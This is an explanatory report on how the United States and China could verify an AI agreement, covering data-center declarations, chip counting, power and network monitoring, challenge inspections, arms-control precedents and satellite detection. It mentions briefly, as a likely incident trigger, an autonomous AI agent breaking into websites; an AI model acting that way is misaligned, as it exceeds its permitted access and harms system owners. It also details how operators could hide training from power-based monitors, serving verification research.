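# Declared-Site Monitoring and Challenge Inspections in a US–China AI Agreement

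## The two approaches and the state of US–China talks

Declared-site monitoring and challenge inspections are two methods by which the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an agreement to limit artificial intelligence. Under declared-site monitoring, each country lists its large data centers and lets the other meter them continuously. In a challenge inspection, one country demands a short-notice visit to a place it suspects, even if that place is unlisted or is a military base. No such agreement exists. Researchers have written proposals, and arms control offers precedents, but the two governments have gone no further than a dialogue on AI risks and a promise to warn each other of serious incidents.

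Each country would want checks because one-sided restraint could leave it at a strategic disadvantage. A state that cannot trust others to limit their AI may therefore refuse to limit its own, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). This working paper, written mostly at the American research institute RAND, is based on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, and had not been formally peer reviewed when it came out. It is still a good place to start because it divides verification into parts, and the two methods fit different parts.

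### Why an agreement would count chips

Proposals for an AI agreement usually set limits on large collections of AI chips, because chips are easier to keep track of than models or training methods. A trained model is a file that can be copied onto drives small enough to carry out of a building, and training methods are ideas that spread through papers and the people who know them. Few factories can make the best chips, and training a leading model takes thousands of them, which need a building, a power supply and cooling. Baker and colleagues consider only uses of thousands of AI chips over multiple months, reasoning that rules at this scale reach the most advanced systems without intruding on smaller users.

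A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation, such as the multiplication of two decimal numbers. Training a model takes an enormous number of them, and total FLOP measures the size of a training run. (FLOP per second is a different quantity, the speed of a chip.)

An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity equal to one H100, a data center chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ (a million billion) FLOP per second in the number format common in training. A chip with half that speed counts as half an H100-equivalent, so a single figure can cover a mix of American and Chinese chips. The figure is rough because it leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, which both affect how well a large cluster can train a model.

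Engineers usually measure a data center's size by the electrical power it can draw, in megawatts (MW), or millions of watts. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so ten thousand of them draw up to 7 MW. The other server components, the network and the cooling might bring the whole site to 13 or 14 MW.

A simple calculation connects these units. Let 10,000 H100s run for 90 days, about 7.8 million seconds, at 40 percent of their top speed, a plausible rate for a large training run:

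10,000 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A thousand H100s could do the same work in 900 days. A ceiling on FLOP therefore limits the product of the number of chips, their speed and the time they run, and an outsider can hope to measure or bound each of these. Power is the easiest quantity to observe from a distance, but it is a loose guide to computation because newer chips do more work per watt. A ceiling in megawatts that suited one generation of chips would permit much larger training runs with the next.

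None of this shows that a ceiling on computing is the right rule. Baker and colleagues note that even if a state could prove it trained a model with fewer than a given number of operations, someone would still have to show that the number addresses the danger. They also consider broader rules, such as a duty to test new models before large-scale deployment for the help they give to people trying to make weapons of mass destruction. Such a rule still depends on knowing which models exist and how the computing was used.

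### Two questions and two packages

Baker and colleagues split verification into two goals. The first is to verify that *declared* uses of large-scale computing comply with the rules. The inspecting state would have to confirm that the trained models and their outputs were produced as the inspected state claims, and that the models, data and code have the properties the rules require. The second is to verify that there are no *undeclared* uses. The inspecting state would have to account for all the computing at known AI data centers and satisfy itself that there are no hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips.

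In this framework, "declared" applies to a use of computing. It can also apply to a place. A declared site is a data center that a state has itself put on the agreement's list, and an undeclared site is any place not on that list, whether an ordinary building or a hidden data center. The distinction between uses and places matters because a state could cheat at a declared site by running a secret training job on chips that the other side knows about.

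Continuous metering, the use of permanent instruments to record power, network traffic or chip activity, is suited to detecting this. It supports compute accounting, which checks whether the computing work a site reports matches what its chips could have done. Take the 10,000 H100s from the example above. If the power meter shows heavy use for 90 days and the operator reports jobs worth 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about two thirds of the likely total is unexplained. There may be an innocent explanation, such as inefficient software, but the inspecting state knows what to ask about. Metering therefore helps check whether a known data center is doing the work its operator declares, and whether it is doing anything else. It does not establish whether a model is safe, which requires testing the model, and it provides no information about buildings without meters.

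For hidden data centers, an agreement needs other tools, such as challenge inspections. Baker and colleagues do not include these among their six main "layers" of verification. Three layers are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors for quantities such as power. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. Satellite images and open sources supplement the six layers. Intelligence and whistleblowers can raise a suspicion, sometimes a strong one, about a particular building. The main reason to consider adding challenge inspections is that a right to inspect the building offers a way to settle that suspicion.

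Under the pure metering package, each country declares every data center above an agreed size and lets the other country install its own instruments, or jointly vetted ones, which send readings for as long as the agreement lasts. Inspectors have no right to go anywhere else. The inspected state knows in advance which rooms foreigners will enter and what their equipment will record, so it can keep its military computing away from them. The main complaint is that the list may be incomplete. Suppose, for illustration, that a country owns a million H100-equivalents and declares 98 percent of them. The remaining 20,000 could carry out a training run of about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days while every meter in the country gave accurate readings. A government that already distrusts the other side will raise this complaint first, and better meters would not resolve it.

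A package that relies only on challenge inspections has no permanent instruments. Each country watches the other with its national technical means (its own satellites, signals interception and other remote intelligence collection). When it suspects a covert program (AI development above the agreed limit, run by or with the knowledge of the other state and hidden from its partner), it names a place and demands entry within a short time. The inspected state might refuse. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, and that others could presume from it that the state was breaking the substantive rules as well. The main complaint about challenge inspections is that the inspector may be a spy. Someone who comes to look for AI chips at an air base will see other things there, and a state could invent a suspicion in order to send him.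 The usual answer is managed access, which means rules that let the inspected state cover or withhold secrets while still answering the inspectors' question. How well that could work at a military site is one of the hardest questions in the subject. A less obvious weakness is that a visit only shows what is in a building on one day. If the inspectors find a legal data center, they will not learn from its racks what the chips were computing last month.

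The two approaches draw different objections, which is why they look complementary on paper, but neither is ready for use. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around the chip-based and sensor-based layers until research on them makes substantial progress, and many of the devices do not yet exist. The layers that rely on people need less preparation, but how well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

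### Where the talks stand

As of the start of December 2026, the United States and China had not agreed to any limit on AI development, list of data centers, metering or inspections. They had agreed only to much more modest steps.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start intergovernmental talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. The first session took place in September during a round of trade negotiations in the United States, as a spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Taiwanese news site UDN, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China–US AI dialogue gets under way"), names Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as the chairmen. The officials who negotiate tariffs are thus also responsible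 for the AI talks. If the talks ever turned to inspections, both delegations would presumably need arms-control specialists as well.

Expectations were low when Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit later that month. Trump wrote on social media that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was also China's position. The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026) reports this remark along with Xi's call to keep AI "always under human control".

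Each government then published its own account of the results. The White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on 25 September, and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs released *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) on the 26th. The White House's wording on AI nearly matches that of China's State Council, judging by the passages in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both describe a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The White House calls AI "Super Intelligence" or SI, Trump's preferred name, and claimed that both sides had agreed to use it, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

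The incident channel is the most concrete result, but its terms are still vague. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. He said both governments would first need domestic rules requiring their major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Such a channel falls short of verification because the state sending a warning chooses what to disclose and the recipient has no right to check. But the domestic reporting rules have something in common with declared-site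 monitoring, since a government also cannot provide a list of data centers unless it can make companies disclose what they have.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that current relations would allow. In remarks reported by VOA, he argued that China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any talks on cooperation.

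Bessent gave somewhat more detail in New York on 10 November, when he addressed the National Committee on US–China Relations. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), and he spoke of a growing need "to engage in new areas of risk management". *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports the same plan. Shared testing methods could help a later agreement, because an inspecting state needs a test that both sides accept to check whether a declared model meets the rules. Under Bessent's proposal, however, the two sides would compare methods without having to show each other their results.

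Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding that a human must take part whenever AI makes a military decision, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". VOA reported that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. The Chinese version is more general. Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the state news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff (2026). The Czech news site Centrum.cz, in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An algorithm must not decide over life and death"), found no mention of specific limits on military systems in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account. It also noted a narrower precedent from November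 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

So the Shenzhen understanding is, at most, an oral statement of principle that one side has described in more detail than the other. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Chip counts and power meters would help little, because the rule concerns who gives an order, and a commander could break it with a small computer.

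After the summit, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, The Epoch Times). He gave no details, and he ruled out regulation that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Bessent told CNBC that the United States "must stay ahead". The two governments may have discussed more in private than they have published, but nothing in the public record points to a ceiling on computing.

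Another session of the dialogue was due before the end of November. UDN reported that it was scheduled for the 27th, again within the trade negotiations. Neither government appears to have published a result by 1 December. Three days before the scheduled session, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the China–US AI dialogue discuss next?"), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, proposed that the talks take up what developers must do before they release a system. Even this proposal to take the talks further does not address the amount of computing.

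Meanwhile, the two countries are in open dispute over chips. On 1 December, China's Commerce Ministry condemned American rules restricting remote access to computing power overseas as an attempt to suppress Chinese AI, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*. The two countries would have to negotiate any agreement that counted chips while Washington was using its control over chips to hold China back.

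## How declared data centers would be listed and metered

Declared-site monitoring would begin with each state telling the other where its large data centers are, who runs them, how many AI chips of each type they hold and how much power they can draw. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), companies that rent out computing power already record their hardware, their power draw and the chip-hours each customer uses, because they need these figures to run the business. A government would still have to compel every large operator to report, and then be willing to pass the reports abroad. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft agreement with commentary, treats such reports as a primary source for both domestic authorities and international verifiers.

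The agreement would also have to set a minimum size for listed sites. A high cutoff keeps the list short, but operators could link several data centers below it and train one model across them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give a 5,000-chip site as an example of one that could be linked this way, and conclude that even fairly small data centers may need monitoring. Twenty such sites would hold 100,000 chips, as many as one very large data center. Lowering the cutoff would make it harder to train a model on unlisted sites, but it would also open more private and government buildings to foreign inspectors.

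### The first count and the building

Inspectors would next visit the listed sites to count chips, which needs no new technology. Scher and Thiergart think states could immediately start sending inspectors to do this and set up cameras, provided the inspected state lets them in.

Inspectors counting chips have to catch two kinds of false declaration. In the first, the operator has moved some of the listed chips elsewhere. Random sampling detects this fairly well. A site with 100,000 chips, eight to a server, has 12,500 servers. If 1 percent of these were empty boxes, inspectors who opened 300 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. In the second, the building holds more chips than the operator declared. Sampling the declared servers can't reveal the extra chips, so inspectors also have to know that they have seen every room.

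The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, uses a procedure called design information verification. Its inspectors compare a plant with its drawings, preferably during construction, to make sure that it has no hidden rooms or piping. Baker and colleagues suggest the same for data centers, where inspectors would also look for hidden power cables and for backup generators that bypass the meter. The method is old and needs only simple tools. But the inspected state would have to hand over floor plans and wiring diagrams, which would also help anyone planning to sabotage or bomb the site. Most of the data centers on the first list would also already be built, so inspectors could not check them during construction.

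Inspectors must also establish how fast each chip is, because later calculations depend on it. A manufacturer's data sheet may not be enough, because the manufacturer could be helping its own government to cheat. Baker and colleagues propose comparing the chips with known reference chips or, for more precision, removing sample chips' layers one by one and scanning them. The second method would reveal a lot about the chips' design. American inspectors would presumably want to use it on Chinese chips, and the makers of those chips would have good reason to object.

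After the inspectors leave, cameras and seals show whether the count is still valid. Tamper-evident cameras record whether anyone adds or removes a server, and seals show whether anyone has opened a rack or a meter box. Security cameras are already standard in data centers, and the IAEA has long used tamper-evident seals on nuclear material. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) considers the IAEA's use of seals the most significant precedent for detailed inspection of hardware.

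Data centers would be harder to keep sealed than nuclear stores because technicians constantly need access to the racks. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that a Meta training run on about 16,000 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, mostly from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. A site with 100,000 chips might have dozens of faults a day. The agreement would need a routine for making repairs on camera and recording the serial numbers of removed and replacement parts. Without one, seals would be broken so often that a broken seal would not be useful evidence of tampering.

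### Compute accounting

Once the inspecting state knows the chips, it can estimate how much work they did:

computing done = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips reach. At 40 percent utilization, a site with 100,000 H100s would do about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, ten times the earlier total for 10,000 H100s.

If the inspecting state's estimate could be wrong by 5 percent, about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP could go unaccounted for, equal to the output of 5,000 of the chips over the same 90 days.

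Published figures for training runs give a sense of the scale. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ for its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024. The developer's figures for model size and training data imply a little over 3 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, so the 5 percent gap could cover four such runs. The gap is much smaller relative to xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, which Epoch AI estimated at several times 10²⁶. The newest of these figures is almost two years old, and the leading runs of late 2026 are probably larger.

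So a 5 percent error at one site might let a state secretly train a model that would have been at the frontier a few years earlier, but it would not be enough for a current frontier model. The state might be able to do more by combining the margins of several sites. The same margin would also allow more capable models over time, because developers keep finding ways to get equal capability from less computing. Baker and colleagues therefore expect external instruments to work best early in an agreement, while a small undeclared fraction is still tolerable.

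The 5 percent figure is only an assumption, and utilization is the least certain term in the formula. Inspectors can count chips and measure elapsed time, but they cannot determine utilization by examining a machine from the outside. According to Baker and colleagues, utilization ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the type of work, the hardware and the software. They describe three ways around this problem.

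The first is to assume that the operator is efficient. The inspecting state counts the hours in which the chips were active and calculates how many the declared jobs would have needed at the best utilization achievable in practice. Suppose the operator of the 100,000 chips declares 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP and experts think 50 percent utilization was possible. The declared work then needed only 72 of the 90 days. At the same efficiency, the other 18 days would allow nearly 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, five times the margin in the earlier example. Because inefficient software could also explain the gap, Baker and colleagues suggest helping honest operators reach the assumed efficiency. Between the United States and China, as they acknowledge, this would amount to technology transfer, which Washington currently tries to prevent.

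The second way is to infer the number of operations from power. Training software often repeats some calculations to save memory, so the chip performs more operations than the model requires, and the agreement would have to cap the ratio of operations performed to operations required. The third way is to check whether the chips' power draw or data traffic follows the pattern expected from the declared job. Kimpson, a researcher at the University of Melbourne, tested versions of the second and third methods in 2026, partly with Baker, and the results were much better for one than for the other.

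### What power meters can measure

Electricity meters are the most mature of the instruments, and data centers already have facility-wide ones. A facility-wide meter reveals little beyond the site's hourly activity, although that could still interest a foreign intelligence service. The difficulty is converting energy use to computing operations.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a perfect meter would fail to exclude. They start from the fact that an operation has no fixed energy cost. On an Nvidia A100, the generation before the H100, the cost of one operation in a common 16-bit format varied between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mostly with the values of the numbers being multiplied. An operator could run the declared job on cheap numbers, let the inspecting state believe that the numbers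 were expensive, and spend the difference on something else:

largest hidden work = (spread in cost per declared operation × declared operations + uncertainty in idle energy) ÷ lowest cost per hidden operation

The spread is 1.09 picojoules. The cheapest hidden operation, in an 8-bit format, cost 0.51. Each declared operation could therefore pay for about two hidden ones. A second limit applies, since hidden work also has to fit into whatever time the declared work leaves free. With both limits in place, the worst case is hidden work equal to 1.16 times everything the chip could do in the declared format. (The figure can exceed 1 because 8-bit operations run at twice the speed.)

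That is an upper bound, and it may be unreachable. But the researchers also ran an actual deception. They matched an honest run and a cheating run in total energy, and the cheating run hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity while the declared work occupied about a fifth of it. The inspecting state can shrink the bound by adding other checks and assumptions, each on top of the ones before:

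| What the inspecting state can check or assume | Largest hidden work, as a share of the chip's capacity |
|---|---|
| The declared job ran in the declared number format | 1.16 |
| It can re-run the declared job on its own hardware, and knows the clock speed at which the original ran | 0.34 |
| The hidden work costs at least as much energy as the two realistic AI workloads tested | 0.071 |
| The chip's background power is that of a working chip, not a cold one | 0.059 |

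The second row is not achievable yet, because nobody has a deployable way to observe the clock speed of a chip that the other side controls. Without that measurement, re-running the job leaves the bound at about 1. The third row is a guess about what a cheater would want to compute.

Even the last row shows a larger error than the 5 percent assumption. In the example of 100,000 H100s, an error of 5 percent in the work done is 2 percent of peak capacity, because the chips run at 40 percent of peak. If the 0.059 ratio for one A100 held for the whole site, the error would be about 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than Meta used for Llama 3.1. The ratio may not carry over, because Kimpson and colleagues measured single chips with the chips' own energy counters and offer no version of the formula for a facility. They expect a meter on the power feed to do worse, since it would also measure power used for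 cooling and lost in conversion. On this evidence, a power meter cannot by itself support a tight ceiling on FLOP.

Meters look more useful for recognizing what kind of work is under way. In a large training run, the chips compute together and then exchange results, so power rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that tracks this cycle as it drifts. With a facility meter that takes at least two readings a second, the software detected 96 percent or more of undisguised training runs, at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent for each five-minute window. A day has 288 such windows, so a site where no training was under way would trigger about three alarms a day if inspectors treated each window separately.

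Only one of eight disguises defeated the method over five-minute windows. It varied the amount of work in each training step to an extreme degree, which hid up to 73 percent of the windows. Over a full day, the software still caught at least 87 percent of runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per run. In small training experiments, the disguise also forced the operator to use 93 to 267 percent more computing for the same result. These results are encouraging, but the power data were simulated, and the method also responds to any job with a similar rhythm. It was designed to find training at a site that had declared something else, so it would help much less at a site with permission to train, where the question is how much training takes place.

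A sensor on each chip can detect more. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of work. He fitted a statistical model only to permitted activity (idling and answering queries) and had it flag everything else. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In continuous use, it found all 188 episodes of training hidden among queries, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

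The weak point is the recording of permitted work, which inspectors have to make on the operator's own chips. Kimpson's model sets its alarm threshold from 340 windows of such work. When he added 18 windows of training, the alarm stopped detecting one type of hidden training, and its behavior on permitted work showed no sign of the problem. Inspectors would have to witness the recordings and later run their own training jobs to test the alarm. They would also need to record every kind of work the operator declares, and a commercial data center does far more kinds than Kimpson's chip, which ran one small model.

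An alarm would not prove a violation either, because the chip activity that triggered it could be off the declared list by mistake or be a harmless job. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which inspectors must investigate. With 100,000 chips, even a very low rate of false alarms would give them many to investigate. Baker and colleagues add that keeping error margins small may require a sensor for every chip, and so millions of devices to manufacture and install. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

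### Network taps and records inside the chip

A network tap copies some of the data moving through a cable. Taps between servers would show whether chips are exchanging data in the way the declared job requires. Taps can reveal far more than a power meter can, possibly including the model itself, so most designs keep the contents of the data from inspectors. Taps farther from the chips are easier to install but capture less. Baker and colleagues warn that the strongest taps, which capture all the traffic between individual chips, would require new versions of proprietary hardware that sits beside the chip or in the same package.

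Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, put the tap on every line between the data center and the outside world. Their device computes a hash of everything that passes. A hash is a short code that changes if the data change but cannot be used to reconstruct them. The inspecting state receives only the hashes. It later picks some at random, and the operator must produce the matching data for examination in a secure facility. If the operator has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of exposing this, however much traffic there is.

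The boundary tap is meant to stop the operator from secretly getting results out of the building. It does not show what the chips compute, and it depends on guards and cameras to ensure that the building has no other connection and that nobody carries out a drive. The device is still only a specification. Cankaya and colleagues think a few engineers could build a demonstration model in several months, but that would still be far from equipment that both governments would trust at hundreds of sites.

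A simpler idea is to restrict the network instead of reading its traffic. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything outside it. Such a group could answer users' questions, which takes little traffic, but could hardly join a large training run, in which chips must constantly exchange updates to the model. Inspectors would need to examine and monitor the cabling, but they would not need to see any code. This would suit data centers that a state declares for serving models only.

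Records made by the chip itself would in principle be the most informative, because a chip could sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a given model. Software for a limited version of this already exists. But the chip may not be trustworthy. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's protected-computing features, and the owner of a monitored chip has unlimited, unsupervised access to it. The inspecting state may also distrust the factory that made the chip. Flaws in the circuits generally cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

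Separate security processors, mounted next to existing chips in a tamper-proof enclosure, might avoid the need to replace those chips. They could save snapshots of the chips' memory for comparison with the declared job. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years. Neither government has announced a program to build one for this purpose.

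### Routine visits and the value of access

A meter that continuously sent its readings abroad would give the inspecting state prompt warning, but it would also put a foreign transmitter inside a sensitive building. Baker and colleagues prefer the IAEA's practice, in which inspectors read the devices on site while the owner watches, and the owner may take apart a random sample of the devices to look for hidden functions. The delay in warning then depends on the time between visits. If inspectors came every three months, a 90-day training run could finish before anyone read the log.

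On a routine visit, inspectors would also check seals, recount some of the servers and go through the records of large training runs. Most of the mechanisms that Scher and Thiergart review for verifying a US–China deal need years of research, but they argue that physical access can often replace the missing technology. For example, chips would need better security than they have today to prove their location electronically, but inspectors with a camera can confirm it now.

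The claim holds for questions about hardware but is weaker for questions about computation, since a person looking at a rack cannot see whether it is training a model. Access still helps indirectly with those questions. Inspectors who may look at the code for a while can record what permitted work looks like, as Kimpson's method requires, and inspectors who control the cabling can enforce a bandwidth limit. Scher and Thiergart themselves call it "a tall order" to build a computing facility that both sides trust enough to re-run each other's jobs. Substituting access for engineering also means admitting more foreigners to more rooms.

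*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight published proposals and found that seven include on-site inspectors. One of the seven is *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025). For known sites, Koopmanschap and Barten list its measures as inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, instruments on and around the chips, bandwidth limits, cryptographic evidence of what a training run did, and approval by an authority before training starts. It also includes challenge inspections, so it does not rely on metering alone. Cankaya and colleagues credit it with the idea of a "digital perimeter", a boundary at which the operator commits to a record of all traffic, and build on that idea in their own device.

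Koopmanschap and Barten expect a full set of such measures to be technically sufficient at known facilities, because if doubts remain, the authorities can always switch the site off and verify that it stays off. This is technically correct, but their analysis leaves out sovereignty. A state required to close a billion-dollar data center because a foreign inspector could not explain its electricity use would probably leave the agreement instead.

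### Listed missile sites under the INF Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union operated a system of this kind under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in December 1987. The treaty required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The two sides exchanged lists of missiles, launchers and bases. Inspectors visited the listed sites to confirm the starting numbers and watched the destruction. Afterwards they had a yearly quota of short-notice visits to listed sites, and the quota fell from 20 to 10 over thirteen years. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

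At two factories the monitoring was permanent. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk, in the Urals, had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, a permitted intercontinental missile with a very similar first stage. Up to 30 American inspectors lived there and watched the gate around the clock. They measured vehicles large enough to carry a missile, and later had an X-ray machine for looking into rail cars, but they had no right to roam the production halls. Soviet inspectors had matching rights at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. The arrangement lasted until 2001. Like a tap at the boundary of a data center, it checked what left the building and let the owner keep the inside private.

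The treaty gave neither side the right to inspect anywhere else, largely because of Washington. In early 1987 American negotiators had proposed short-notice inspections wherever one side suspected hidden missiles. The demand had seemed safe because the Soviet Union had for decades rejected intrusive inspections as spying. Under Gorbachev, however, Moscow began to accept such inspections. American intelligence agencies, military services and defense contractors then had to consider which of their own buildings Soviet officers might ask to enter. In August 1987 the United States withdrew the demand and settled for the listed sites and the factory gates.

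The Reagan administration had a respectable argument for the change. By then the two sides had agreed to ban the missiles completely, and a total ban is easier to verify than a cap. A single missile seen anywhere would prove a violation, and an army that cannot test its missiles or train with them gradually loses confidence in them. An AI agreement that capped computing would lack both advantages, because hundreds of thousands of legal chips would remain in daily use and an illegal training run would look much like a legal one. Inspectors at a data center would have to estimate a quantity, with the error margins described above, whereas the Votkinsk inspectors had to decide whether a rail car held a forbidden rocket stage.

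### Iraq's parallel program

IAEA inspectors in Iraq had a correct list of the nuclear material at declared sites but still missed a weapons program. Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and had placed its declared material under IAEA safeguards. Inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research center near Baghdad about twice a year, checked the reactor fuel and found it all there, most recently in November 1990.

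After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it in April 1991 to submit to much wider inspections. Within months these uncovered a large secret effort to enrich uranium, mainly with huge electromagnets, a method that most experts considered obsolete. Iraq had built an enrichment plant at Tarmiya that it had not declared. It had also done some of the secret work at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that the inspectors did not visit. The IAEA could legally request special inspections at other locations but had not done so in Iraq, so in practice its inspectors checked only what Iraq had declared.

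After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also started a crash program to turn its declared, safeguarded reactor fuel into one bomb, hoping to extract the uranium between two inspections. The Gulf War ended the attempt. More frequent visits or continuous cameras might have exposed this plan, but they would not have revealed Tarmiya, the equivalent of an undeclared data center. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol. States that accept it declare much more of their nuclear activity and give inspectors access to more places, including some where the state has declared no nuclear material.

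## How an undeclared data center might be found

Challenge inspections are unlikely to find an undeclared data center unless other evidence points to its location. Even a right to enter any building in Iraq would not have taken inspectors to Tarmiya without a reason to go there. An agreement would limit the number of visits, and both the United States and China are too large to search at random. Suppose one hidden data center stands among 1,000 large buildings with enough power, and inspectors may make 20 visits a year, the starting quota under the INF Treaty. Random visits would give them a 2 percent chance of reaching the right building in a year. If other evidence narrowed the list to 40 buildings, the chance would be 50 percent. Baker and colleagues therefore treat inspections for hidden sites as a supplement to other methods, which must first identify the suspect sites.

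Koopmanschap and Barten consider this search the part of an agreement most likely to fail, and they write that without it an agreement monitors "only the compute that actors choose to show". They divide enforcement into three problems: stopping monitored facilities from breaking the rules, steering newly made chips into monitored facilities, and detecting chips that are already somewhere else. As the limit on computing falls, monitoring known chips costs more but still works, because inspectors can watch each chip individually. Tracking new chips also still works, because only a few companies can make the most important parts. Detection stops working, because a small data center resembles an ordinary building and there are far more small buildings than large ones.

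*Verification for International AI Governance* is more hopeful, finding that states could verify rules on AI development in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. The two views are compatible if the forbidden activity needs a large data center, so a lot depends on how small a site the other side can find.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts methods by the access they require. Satellites need little or no permission from the suspected country, but many other methods require it. These methods can still be useful, although a state with something to hide would have some influence over how well they work.

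### What satellites can see

A data center turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outside. According to the technology news site TechSpot, researchers at Epoch AI look for cooling units on roofs and around the edges of buildings, then estimate a site's power from the size of this equipment. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) combines satellite images of a Google site in Nebraska with a model of the cooling equipment, regulatory filings and data on chips. It estimates 237 MW for the computing equipment and about 199,000 H100-equivalents.

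Large data centers can be found without espionage, but smaller ones are harder to find. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has identified facilities that house 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or about 3 million. The other 85 percent are mostly not hidden. They are missing from the count because Epoch AI looked only for large facilities that it could confirm from public sources, though it also expects to overlook some sites completely. Epoch AI warns in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that many data centers below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of computing power.

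Koopmanschap and Barten describe how the visible signs diminish as sites get smaller. They assume about one kilowatt per chip, a little less than the whole-site estimate used earlier. The worldwide counts are estimates from 2023 and are probably too low at the upper end.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Data centers above this power worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chiller plants | 335 to 1,325 |
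| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | No separate estimate |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units, or nothing distinctive | 10,000 to 30,000 |

A 10 MW data center's cooling equipment looks unusually large for its building. Ten thousand chips fit into about 2,000 square meters, and only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. Cooling equipment is therefore a better clue to a data center in its own building than to one inside a big factory.

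Infrared images add a second signal. Scher and Thiergart suggest using them to look for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day because their chips never stop running, but a data center full of ordinary servers would look similar. Aircraft and drones can take much sharper pictures than satellites, but those pictures also show only the outside of the building, and a state can close its airspace to them.

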